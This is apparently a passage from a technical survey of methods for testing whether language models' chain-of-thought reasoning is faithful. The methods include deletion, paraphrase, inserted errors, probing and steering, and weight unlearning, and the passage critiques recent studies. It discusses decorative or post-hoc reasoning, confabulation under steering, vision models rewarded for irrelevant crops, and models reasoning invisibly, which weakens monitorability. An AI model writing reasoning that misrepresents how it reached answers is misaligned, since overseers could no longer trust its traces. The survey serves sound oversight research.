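**Filler tokens.** The experimenter replaces the whole trace with a row of dots. If the model is more accurate with the dots than with no trace, it may be using the extra tokens for computation that it does not write down. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain. On some tasks accuracy fell slightly as the row grew longer, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Any edit that produces unnatural text can change answers in this way.

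In the **paraphrasing** test, a second model, which cannot see the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, for instance as "Three boxes with four pencils each hold a dozen." The original model then continues from there. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information a reader could not see. In the 2023 study, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not paraphrase entire traces because the last sentences usually state the answer, and the model could copy it.

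**Single-step removal.** The experimenter deletes one sentence and keeps all the others. Researchers count the sentence as necessary if the answer changes, and often call it decorative if it does not. Deleting "3 boxes of 4 make 12" leaves "12 − 5 = 7" in place, so the model can read both the 12 and the answer from the remaining sentence. Single-step removal is especially prone to this overdetermination problem, which the theory section describes. The 2023 study did not include this test, but it has since become common.

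### Early results across tasks and model sizes

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, with an average of four sentences each. For early answering, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace it was given, and used the area above that curve as a score. The score is roughly the average share of answers that changed, so 0 means no cut changed the answer. They scored the test with inserted mistakes the same way.

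| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The same model's reliance on its traces therefore varied widely by task. On AQuA, having the trace changed more than 60 percent of its answers, while on the three tasks with the lowest scores it changed fewer than 10 percent. How much the answers depended on the trace also had little to do with how much the trace helped, since a step can be causally necessary for a wrong answer. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but left accuracy almost the same, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

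Inserted mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on all eight tasks, probably because a false number can mislead a model that would have recalculated a missing one. (The next section covers an experiment that compares deleting a whole trace with replacing it.) Chance may also explain part of the difference. After a mistake, the model writes new sentences by random sampling, so it may occasionally reach a different answer even without the error.

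Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without a trace, a test that needs less computation. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one. On addition problems, larger models depended less on their traces, and all models depended less on them for easier sums. The researchers concluded that a less capable model may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters.

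### The confound with accuracy

Accuracy alone can explain the ARC Easy result. If a model is right 96 percent of the time without a trace and 96 percent of the time with one, it must be right both ways on at least 92 percent of the questions. Each multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so the model gives the same answer both ways on those questions. High accuracy without a trace therefore keeps the measured dependence low, however the model uses the trace when it has one.

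Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes on three families of public models and found some of the same trends. Larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often than smaller ones. The small Pythia models showed a V-shaped curve like that of Anthropic's models, but with its lowest point at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

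They then found that the weakest models often gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a trace, shuffled the options in between, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They divided the original score by this rate:

```
                    share of answers that are the same with and without a trace
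corrected score  =  -----------------------------------------------------------
                    share of letters that stay the same when the options move
```

A model that always picks A gives the same letter 100 percent of the time, both when the trace is removed and when the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 1. A capable model might give the same answer with and without a trace 95 percent of the time. When the experimenter shuffles four options, the right one keeps its letter about a quarter of the time, so this model's corrected score is about 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8. A higher score counts as less faithful, so the capable model now looks less faithful than the one that always picks A, although the two looked about equally unfaithful before the correction.

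The corrected score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74, meaning that a straight line accounts for 74 percent of the variation), but the original score was not (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness, because that would count every accurate model as unfaithful by definition. But part of the strong correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that can find the right answer still picks it when its letter changes, which lowers the denominator and raises the score. The warning still holds for capable models, because two right answers to the same question always match.

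The problem grows as models rely less on written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its researchers measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes without writing any working, while earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes, though both times are estimates. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

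A model that can solve school mathematics problems without writing out the steps can redo almost any step that an experimenter deletes, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence about which written steps the model used. To learn more from deletion, researchers would need problems that the model cannot solve without writing out its steps.

### Removing one sentence at a time from 16 models

The widest recent application of single-step removal is *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and o4-mini, on six tasks: film reviews, school mathematics, news topics, medical questions, common sense and science. Most results use several hundred examples per task, but only four models completed all six tasks.

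One study removed one sentence at a time from each trace, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences in a new prompt, and asked for the answer. It defines "necessity" as the share of removals that changed the answer. It also showed the model each sentence alone with the question, and defines "sufficiency" as the share of sentences that brought back the original answer. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). A test costs one or two dollars per model and task.

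The table below gives sufficiency results as the share of answers that changed when only one sentence remained, so that a higher number means more changed answers in every column.

| Model | Reviews: one sentence removed (%) | Reviews: all but one removed (%) | Mathematics: one sentence removed (%) | Mathematics: all but one removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
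| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 55.7 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 98.4 | 87.5 | 98.3 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, while o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely. Across 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2 percent of the time. But the prompt repeats the question, so a model can answer it again without using the steps. Some inputs, such as the review "very, very slow", also require hardly any steps.

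The high figures have a different problem, because the new prompt itself may be causing many of the changed answers. MiniMax wrote about 12 sentences per mathematics problem. Removing one of them changed 28.4 percent of its answers, and removing all but one changed 29.5 percent. If the answers depended on particular sentences, removing about eleven should usually change more answers than removing one. Running the same prompt with the complete trace would show how many changes the prompt causes.

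The results for o4-mini on film reviews are even harder to explain as reasoning. There are only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would return its original answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence, o4-mini did so 1.6 percent of the time. Either it almost always reversed its judgment, or many of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read. In the same study, a faulty program for reading Claude's answers about news topics had produced an accuracy of 27 percent and a necessity of 73 percent. After a correction, the figures were 86 and 3.5 percent. Some of the remaining results resemble the faulty ones, such as Nemotron-Ultra's accuracy of 26 percent and necessity of 73 percent on medical questions.

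Basu and Chakraborty also compare accuracy with and without written reasoning. They call a trace "scaffolding" if it greatly improves accuracy even though no single sentence is necessary. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 2 to 96 percent but removing a sentence changed only 1.4 percent of the answers. Redundancy between sentences could produce this pattern. But the same model scored between 0 and 3 percent on film reviews when told to answer directly, far below chance, and rewording the instruction did not help. This again suggests that the replies were unreadable, so part of the gap in mathematics may also be an artefact.

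They misread an inequality when they argue against overdetermination. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They then take GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent on reviews to imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to bring necessity to zero, because either can supply the answer when the other fails, and one of them could lead directly from the question to the answer.

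Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences between models to reinforcement learning, but the evidence is thin. They classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training because of how it behaved in the test, which makes the argument partly circular. The two DeepSeek models are distilled versions, which the company trained to imitate R1's outputs. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

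A smaller experiment compares tasks within the same model. On invented reviews with one clear cue, removing a sentence from the reasoning changed 3 percent of Claude's answers. On reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it changed 35 percent. The rate rose from 8 to 28 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 percent for GPT-OSS. A model's answer may depend more on its reasoning when the model has to weigh evidence, or the model may be less certain, so that even a small disturbance changes the answer.

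### Measuring confidence instead of changed answers

A test that records only changed answers misses any effect too small to tip the balance. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's confidence instead. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one. Their metric, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of this margin that disappears after an edit:

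```
NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|
```

If the margin for "7" is 4 with the original pencil trace and 1 with a corrupted one, NLDD is 75, although the model still answers 7. A value of 100 means the right answer and the best wrong one are tied. Above 100, the model scores a wrong answer highest, and below 0, the edit has widened the margin for the right one. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by the typical spread of the model's scores so that different models can be compared, but this constant cancels in the formula.

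They tried to keep the edited text natural. In one mathematics problem, they changed "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They limited the change in a trace's length to two tokens and discarded edits to which the model assigned a much lower probability than the original. They also deleted everything after the corrupted step so the model could not correct the error in later sentences. The table shows the results for three small models on logic puzzles about invented categories and on school mathematics. All three models were at least 99 percent accurate with unedited traces.

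| Model | NLDD, logic puzzles | NLDD, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

In mathematics, corrupting a step removed most or nearly all of the margin. In the logic puzzles, it made Gemma more confident. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Gemma had already settled on its answer and that the reasoning interfered. But the value of −52.5 means that the text did affect the answer, since text that the model ignored would give a value near 0. The type of edit may have contributed, because it turned "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added negation may have pushed a model towards answering False. Where False was correct, this would have raised the margin.

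Deleting the later steps also makes the result ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge. A low value may mean that the model does not rely on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer. A high value may come from the corruption or from the deletion itself.

This affects their most prominent result, a "reasoning horizon" after which further steps contribute little. They define it as the step with the highest NLDD and report that it falls 70 to 85 percent of the way through a trace. In their detailed results, its position ranges from 63 to 100 percent, and for two of the three models on the logic puzzles the peak was at the last step, so no steps came after it. Overdetermination would also produce a decline near the end, since by then the earlier sentences often contain all the information needed for the answer.

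Basu and Chakraborty describe two other recent methods that try to separate the steps that matter from the decorative ones. The True Thinking Score, by Zhao and colleagues, measures a step's effect both when the other steps are intact and when they have been disturbed. This should help when a trace states the same result twice. Thought Anchors, by Bogdan and colleagues, generates 100 continuations to estimate how much each sentence matters, and it picks out sentences in which the model plans or goes back on an earlier idea. A later section covers how well step-editing scores agree with traces whose causal role is known.

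### Tool calls and image crops

Some models call outside tools as they reason, and an experimenter can edit what a tool returns. Suppose a model solving 3 × 4 − 5 sends 3 × 4 to a calculator, and the experimenter makes the calculator return 15. If the model answers 10, it used the result. If it answers 7, it may have ignored the calculator or recognised the error. Rejecting a wrong result is sensible, so a low dependence on tool results is not always a fault.

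Image crops let an experimenter test the same trace for both semantic correctness and causal necessity. A model that zooms in on part of a photograph has to specify a region, so the experimenter can check whether the region shows the right thing, then replace it to see whether the answer changes.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* applies both checks to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that learned to zoom in through reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced each crop with a different part of the image that hardly overlapped the original, leaving the written reasoning unchanged. Separately, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the text. GPT-4o also judged whether the original crops supported the model's answer, and then tried to answer the question from the crops alone. The table gives averages for V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details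 in large photographs.

| Model | Accuracy change, wrong text (points) | Accuracy change, wrong crops (points) | Crops support the answer (%) | Crops are enough to answer correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| Model trained with a new reward | −17.80 | −3.66 | 61.3 | 75.9 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops made no statistically significant difference, and at least half of the original crops did not support the answer. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including a crop regardless of what it showed. A model could earn that reward with an arbitrary crop and answer from the rest of its input.

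The new reward depends on whether another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and it favours small crops. Without the preference for small crops, the model tended to meet the first condition trivially by selecting very large regions, sometimes the entire image. This training considerably improved the content of the crops, but the answers' dependence on them did not increase to the same degree. Replacing the crops now lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, a significant but modest effect. On a second benchmark with even larger images, the average effects stayed below 2 points and were not significant. *CodeV* (2025) similarly rewards relevant crops and penalises large, uninformative ones.

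The small effect of wrong crops may understate how much the models used the original ones. Suppose a model zooms in on a dog and writes "the collar is red" before it answers. If an experimenter then replaces the crop but keeps that sentence, the model can still read the colour from its own text. The test therefore measures only the crop's direct influence on the answer, not its indirect influence through the text. The model can also still get the colour from the full photograph. To include the indirect influence, the experimenter would have to replace the crop as soon as the tool returns it and let the model write everything that follows.

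Measuring the change in accuracy hides some effects too. An answer that goes from right to wrong can cancel one that goes from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. Counting changed answers would avoid both problems.

### Why a mislabelled step passes

The crop study could detect wrong content because it separately checked what the crops showed; replacing the crops would not have revealed it. A step-editing test measures whether the answer changes, and any change counts as evidence that the model used the step, whatever the model used it for.

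The `find[dogs]` module that returns only black dogs passes the test easily, because the count depends on its output. A sentence in the written version of the pencil problem can pass for the same reason. Suppose "3 boxes of 4 make 12" only cues the model to output 7, the answer to a similar textbook exercise. Deleting the sentence might lead to a wrong answer, and the test would then count it as a genuine reasoning step. If the experimenter instead changes 12 to 15, the adding-mistakes test scores answers of 10 and 93 alike as changed, although only 10 fits the meaning of the edited sentence.

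Paraphrasing is a partial exception because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. It could expose a model that stores its result in word choice or sentence length, but not a mislabelled step whose real function survives rewording. The textbook reminder's function probably would survive.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare dependence with meaning more directly. For each step, and for the answer, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how much the other earlier steps still influence the model's prediction, and count this extra influence as unfaithful. If the pencil answer follows from "12 − 5 = 7" but also shifts when someone removes a remark about the price of pencils, the trace misrepresents what the answer depends on. In their experiments, answers with more of this extra influence tended to be more uncertain,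 but were not consistently more or less likely to be right.

This measure can detect when the model relied on the wrong sentence, but it is less able to detect when the model relied on the right sentence in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues measure influence as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information doesn't change when values are replaced using a reversible code, so it is the same whether the model treats "12" as the number twelve or as an arbitrary signal that the answer is 7.

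## Looking for the answer inside the model before the reasoning is written

A step-editing test can show that a model gives the same answer without its written steps, but not whether the model had reached that answer before writing them. To find out, researchers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before the reasoning starts. They can then change those activations, or the model's weights, and see whether the answer changes.

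### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict, for example, whether the model will answer yes or no. Researchers choose the weights using prompts for which they have recorded the model's answers, then test the probe on new prompts.

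A simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activation before no answers from the average before yes answers. Real activations contain more than a thousand numbers, but suppose each had only two, with an average of (4, 1) before yes and (1, 1) before no. Subtracting gives the direction (3, 0). A new activation of (5, 1) points almost the same way, so the probe would predict yes. An activation of (1, 5) points mostly in a different direction, so it would predict no.

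A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the answer. As Ye and colleagues point out, that is separate from whether the model uses the information. Activation steering tests for use by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model writes:

```
steered activation = activation + α × (average before "yes" − average before "no")
```

With α = −1, the activation (5, 1) becomes (2, 1), which is closer to the average for no. If many yes answers then become no, something along that direction influences the answer.

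### Predicting the answer at the last token of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both methods to look for pre-committed answers, which a model determines before it writes its chain-of-thought. They studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In the others, it judges whether a statement about the order of three objects follows from some clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

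Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at the final colon. For each task, the researchers used 500 questions to build the probe and another 500 to test it. They assigned yes and no to options A and B at random, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range across the five models and their average accuracy.

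| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

The probes predicted a model's answer whether or not it was correct. The smallest Qwen model answered 67 percent of the anachronism questions correctly, but its probe scored 0.988. A probe that tracked only the true answer could not have predicted the model's mistakes so well.

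Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes do worst on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while they write. Reasoning did raise average accuracy most on that task, by 9.7 points, but it raised accuracy by 9.4 points on sports, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning even though its answers were the easiest for the probes to read, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to read. A low probe score can mean that the model has no answer yet, or that the activation encodes the answer in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

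### Deleting the reasoning and replacing it

Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced it with three dots and asked for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed, with the range across models in brackets.

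| Task | Reasoning deleted | Misleading replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7 (2–14) | 68 (52–78) |
| Social judgments | 1 (0–2) | 18 (10–38) |
| Sports | 24 (10–52) | 36 (16–54) |
| Logical deduction | 6 (0–20) | 32 (18–40) |

Deleting reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronisms task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers, although the models hardly needed their own reasoning there.

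A model can follow inserted reasoning even if it did not need its own reasoning to reach the answer. In the Iwo Jima example, the question alone is enough to show that an iPhone does not belong in 1945, so the model can still use the question if the experimenter deletes the reasoning. If the experimenter instead inserts text that presents the iPhone as ordinary equipment of the period, the text and the question support different answers. The model may then follow the text, because conclusions fit the preceding argument in most of the writing it learned from and in the worked examples in the prompt.

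Deleting the model's own reasoning can therefore leave the answer unchanged even when replacing it with different reasoning would change the answer. Deletion tests whether the text is necessary for the answer, while replacement tests whether new text can override the answer the model would otherwise give. This difference may also explain why inserted mistakes had a larger effect than cuts in Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

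An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is deleted was not necessarily fixed before the reasoning began. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers when its reasoning was deleted, but the probe at the colon scored only 0.690. The model can evidently solve these problems without writing out its reasoning, but it may not do so until the prompt asks for the answer.

The opposite happened with Gemma 2 9B on sports. Its probe scored 0.956, yet deletion changed 52 percent of its answers, about what random guessing would produce. The model answered correctly 78 percent of the time when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, so the three dots may have disrupted its answers.

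### Forcing a wrong answer

In the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the wrong answer. They steered at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe had worked best, and increased the strength until they could no longer parse the responses. When a steered model gave the wrong answer, GPT-5-mini judged whether its reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

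Some responses invented facts that supported the wrong answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a model steered towards answering "yes" to a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others showed non-entailment, where the premises are true but do not support the conclusion. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

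In a random sample of 200 classified responses, the judge labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong. The share of responses with both faults rose as the steering got stronger. When the judge classified the same 200 responses again, 81.5 percent of the labels stayed the same.

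Non-entailment resembles an idle step. The statements about the cars imply that the sports car is not the newest, so the model cannot have reached its answer by following them. It must have used a bypass, although the experimenters had artificially strengthened that bypass.

Confabulation is harder to classify. If the model used the false sentence about Messi to reach its answer, the sentence is invalid but still describes how the model got there, like the written 15 in the pencil problem. If steering had already fixed the answer and the sentence merely agreed with it, the sentence is idle. Correcting the sentence while continuing to steer could help separate these cases.

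Probing and steering together can give evidence of post-hoc reasoning, and therefore of steps that the answer may not depend on. They cannot identify a mislabelled step, because they test a single direction for the answer rather than the contribution of each sentence. Steering also shows what a model writes when an experimenter forces an answer on it, but doesn't measure how often the model confabulates without steering.

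### What the steering changed

A large enough change to the activations could damage the model, and if it then guessed between yes and no, about half of its answers would change. As a control, Cox and colleagues added random directions of the same size, at right angles to the probe's direction. The share of answers these changed levelled off at around 50 percent, but the probe's direction changed more in every combination of model and task. The gap was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions had less effect on them.

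The control has limits. It used randomly selected questions, whereas the steering experiment used only questions the model had answered correctly. A random direction may also represent nothing in the model, and an unrelated direction that does represent something might have a larger effect.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a control that addresses the second problem. They steered models' decisions about whether to call a tool, then repeated the experiment with an unrelated direction, one that separates true from false in logic puzzles. It reversed none of the decisions.

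Steering might also work by raising the score of the word "yes" when the model writes its answer, without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility because they kept steering through the final answer, and they suggest that future experiments stop before it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests a similar explanation for tool choice. Steering switched the model to the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of tool pairs, depending on the model. The researchers compared their steering direction at every layer with one built from the output weights for the tools' names, and concluded that the model makes part of the choice before the output layer.

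The meaning of the probe's direction is also unclear. When Cox and colleagues converted the directions into the words they most favoured, the results included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgments, along with many meaningless fragments. Steering may therefore change a general representation of plausibility, which could change what the model treats as fact. In that case, a sentence like the one about Messi might accurately reflect the altered information.

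### Reasoning models and larger models

The five models that Cox and colleagues tested are small by current standards, and their developers did not train them specifically to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The probe for this model scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering along the probe's direction had almost no more effect than steering along a random one. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on their written text.

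Esakkiraja and colleagues found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model wrote any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on two benchmarks. Steering at the greatest strength reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the steering direction.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song, but with steering it reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. Deciding whether to call a tool may need less written reasoning than solving a logic problem, which could explain part of the difference from GPT-OSS 20B.

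Early answers also appear in large models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace: a probe that combines activations from many tokens, the early answering test, and another language model that reads only the text. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the early answering test identified the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually, especially with DeepSeek-R1. Within the DeepSeek family, the probe was more accurate at the start of the trace in larger models. These experiments did not include steering, so they show that the answer was available early but not how the model used it.

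When a problem does require reasoning, a model may settle on its answer partway through. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) excluded questions that models could answer correctly right away, then applied the early answering test after every sentence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, the jump came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the trace in Gemma 4, depending on the task, and 43 to 68 percent of the way through in GPT-OSS 20B.

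Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. To check this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Changing half of the numbers after the jump changed 28 percent of the answers, although cutting off all the text after the jump changed none. Text the model does not need can therefore still mislead it, as in Cox and colleagues' replacement test.

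A probe in the middle of a trace can also detect the next word rather than a decision about the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles with several named candidates and read activations just before the text mentioned a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the name about to appear 96.6 percent of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, against 18.6 percent by chance. In another model, with different questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was decoded more accurately than the upcoming mention, so the problem is not universal. Cox and colleagues' probes are less exposed to it because they read the activation before the reasoning starts, but that activation may still contain information about the first sentence of the reasoning.

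The risk of misreading is greater when the detector produces language. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, indicated "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that eventually chose driving. But the result depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to the second model. Even with activations from the recommendation itself, the second model identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, and in 2 of 16 when it did not.

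### Erasing a step's information from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the model's stored knowledge intact, so the model may reconstruct what the sentence said. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead remove the information from the model's weights. Suppose a question asks which object conducts electricity, and the model writes "Copper is a metal" before choosing a copper coin. The researchers train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that sentence, then ask it the question again without any written reasoning. If the copy chooses a different object, they conclude that the original model was using the information in the sentence.

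They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model every time. The training targets only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model can still write explanations. It changes only one part of each layer, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. The researchers then check whether the sentence has become less probable, whether answers to other questions have stayed the same, and whether general accuracy has dropped.

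Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Erasing at least one step changed the answer in 22 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Inserting a mistake into the text changed fewer answers in 15 of the 20 combinations. They infer that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness.

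Some of the changed answers may be side effects of the erasure. In the Llama and Mistral models, erasing a step also changed about 2 to 5 percent of answers to other questions from the same dataset. Traces had roughly five steps, and one changed answer was enough to count the whole trace as faithful. If each erasure had an independent 4 percent chance of changing an unrelated answer, the chance that at least one of five erasures would do so is about 18 percent. Side effects at that rate could inflate the results but are too rare to explain most of them.

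Tutek and colleagues also found that the more effectively they erased the steps, the more answers changed, with a correlation of 0.889. They take this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger erasure also does more damage to the rest of the model, and these side effects could produce the same correlation. A control would be to erase an irrelevant sentence just as strongly and ask the model the same question.

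After erasure, the models wrote reasoning that supported a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of the cases examined. The researchers examined only cases where the answer had changed both with and without written reasoning, which makes the high rate less surprising. In a separate study, people rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings were a poor predictor of a step's importance, as measured by the effect of erasing it (correlation 0.15).

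If the answer does not change, the erasure may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the step may not have described anything the model used. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. This assumes that the changes they observed came from the intended erasure.

To compare this measure with text edits, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to prefer traces that scored well on one test, then scored the models on the others. Training for the erasure test improved scores on text-based tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training for one text-editing test often failed to improve scores on another.

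The tests therefore seem to have something in common, but a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model relies more on its reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that models trained for the erasure test stated more of the relevant facts, which gives the test more information to erase. They also note that the method covers only knowledge that the trace mentions, so it cannot detect reliance on anything the model never writes down.

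Erasure measures a different kind of dependence from deletion. Because the altered model answers without written reasoning, the test shows whether answering directly depends on the information in the reasoning sentences. It does not show whether the original model used the sentences it had written. A model that chose the coin first and then wrote down the fact it had used would pass, even though the written sentence had no effect on its choice.

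A mislabelled step could also pass this test, just as it can pass a step-editing test. If "Copper is a metal" matters only because the word "copper" cues a memorised answer, making the sentence less probable could weaken that cue and change the answer.

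## Checking whether a changed step has the effect its wording implies

Most step-editing tests record only whether the answer changes. In an implied-answer test, the experimenter changes a value in a step, works out which answer the new value implies, and checks whether the model gives that answer. This tests both whether the answer depends on the step and whether the step has the effect its wording implies.

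### Changing 12 to 15

In the pencil problem, the model has written "3 boxes of 4 make 12". The experimenter changes the 12 to 15, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The new number implies an answer of 10, because 15 − 5 = 10.

| Answer after the edit | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 7 | The altered number had no effect. Either the step was idle or the model repaired the error. |
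| 10 | The model subtracted 5 from the written number, as the wording implies. |
| Anything else, such as 93 | The altered number had an effect, but not the one its wording implies. The model uses the step in some other way, or the edit confused it. |

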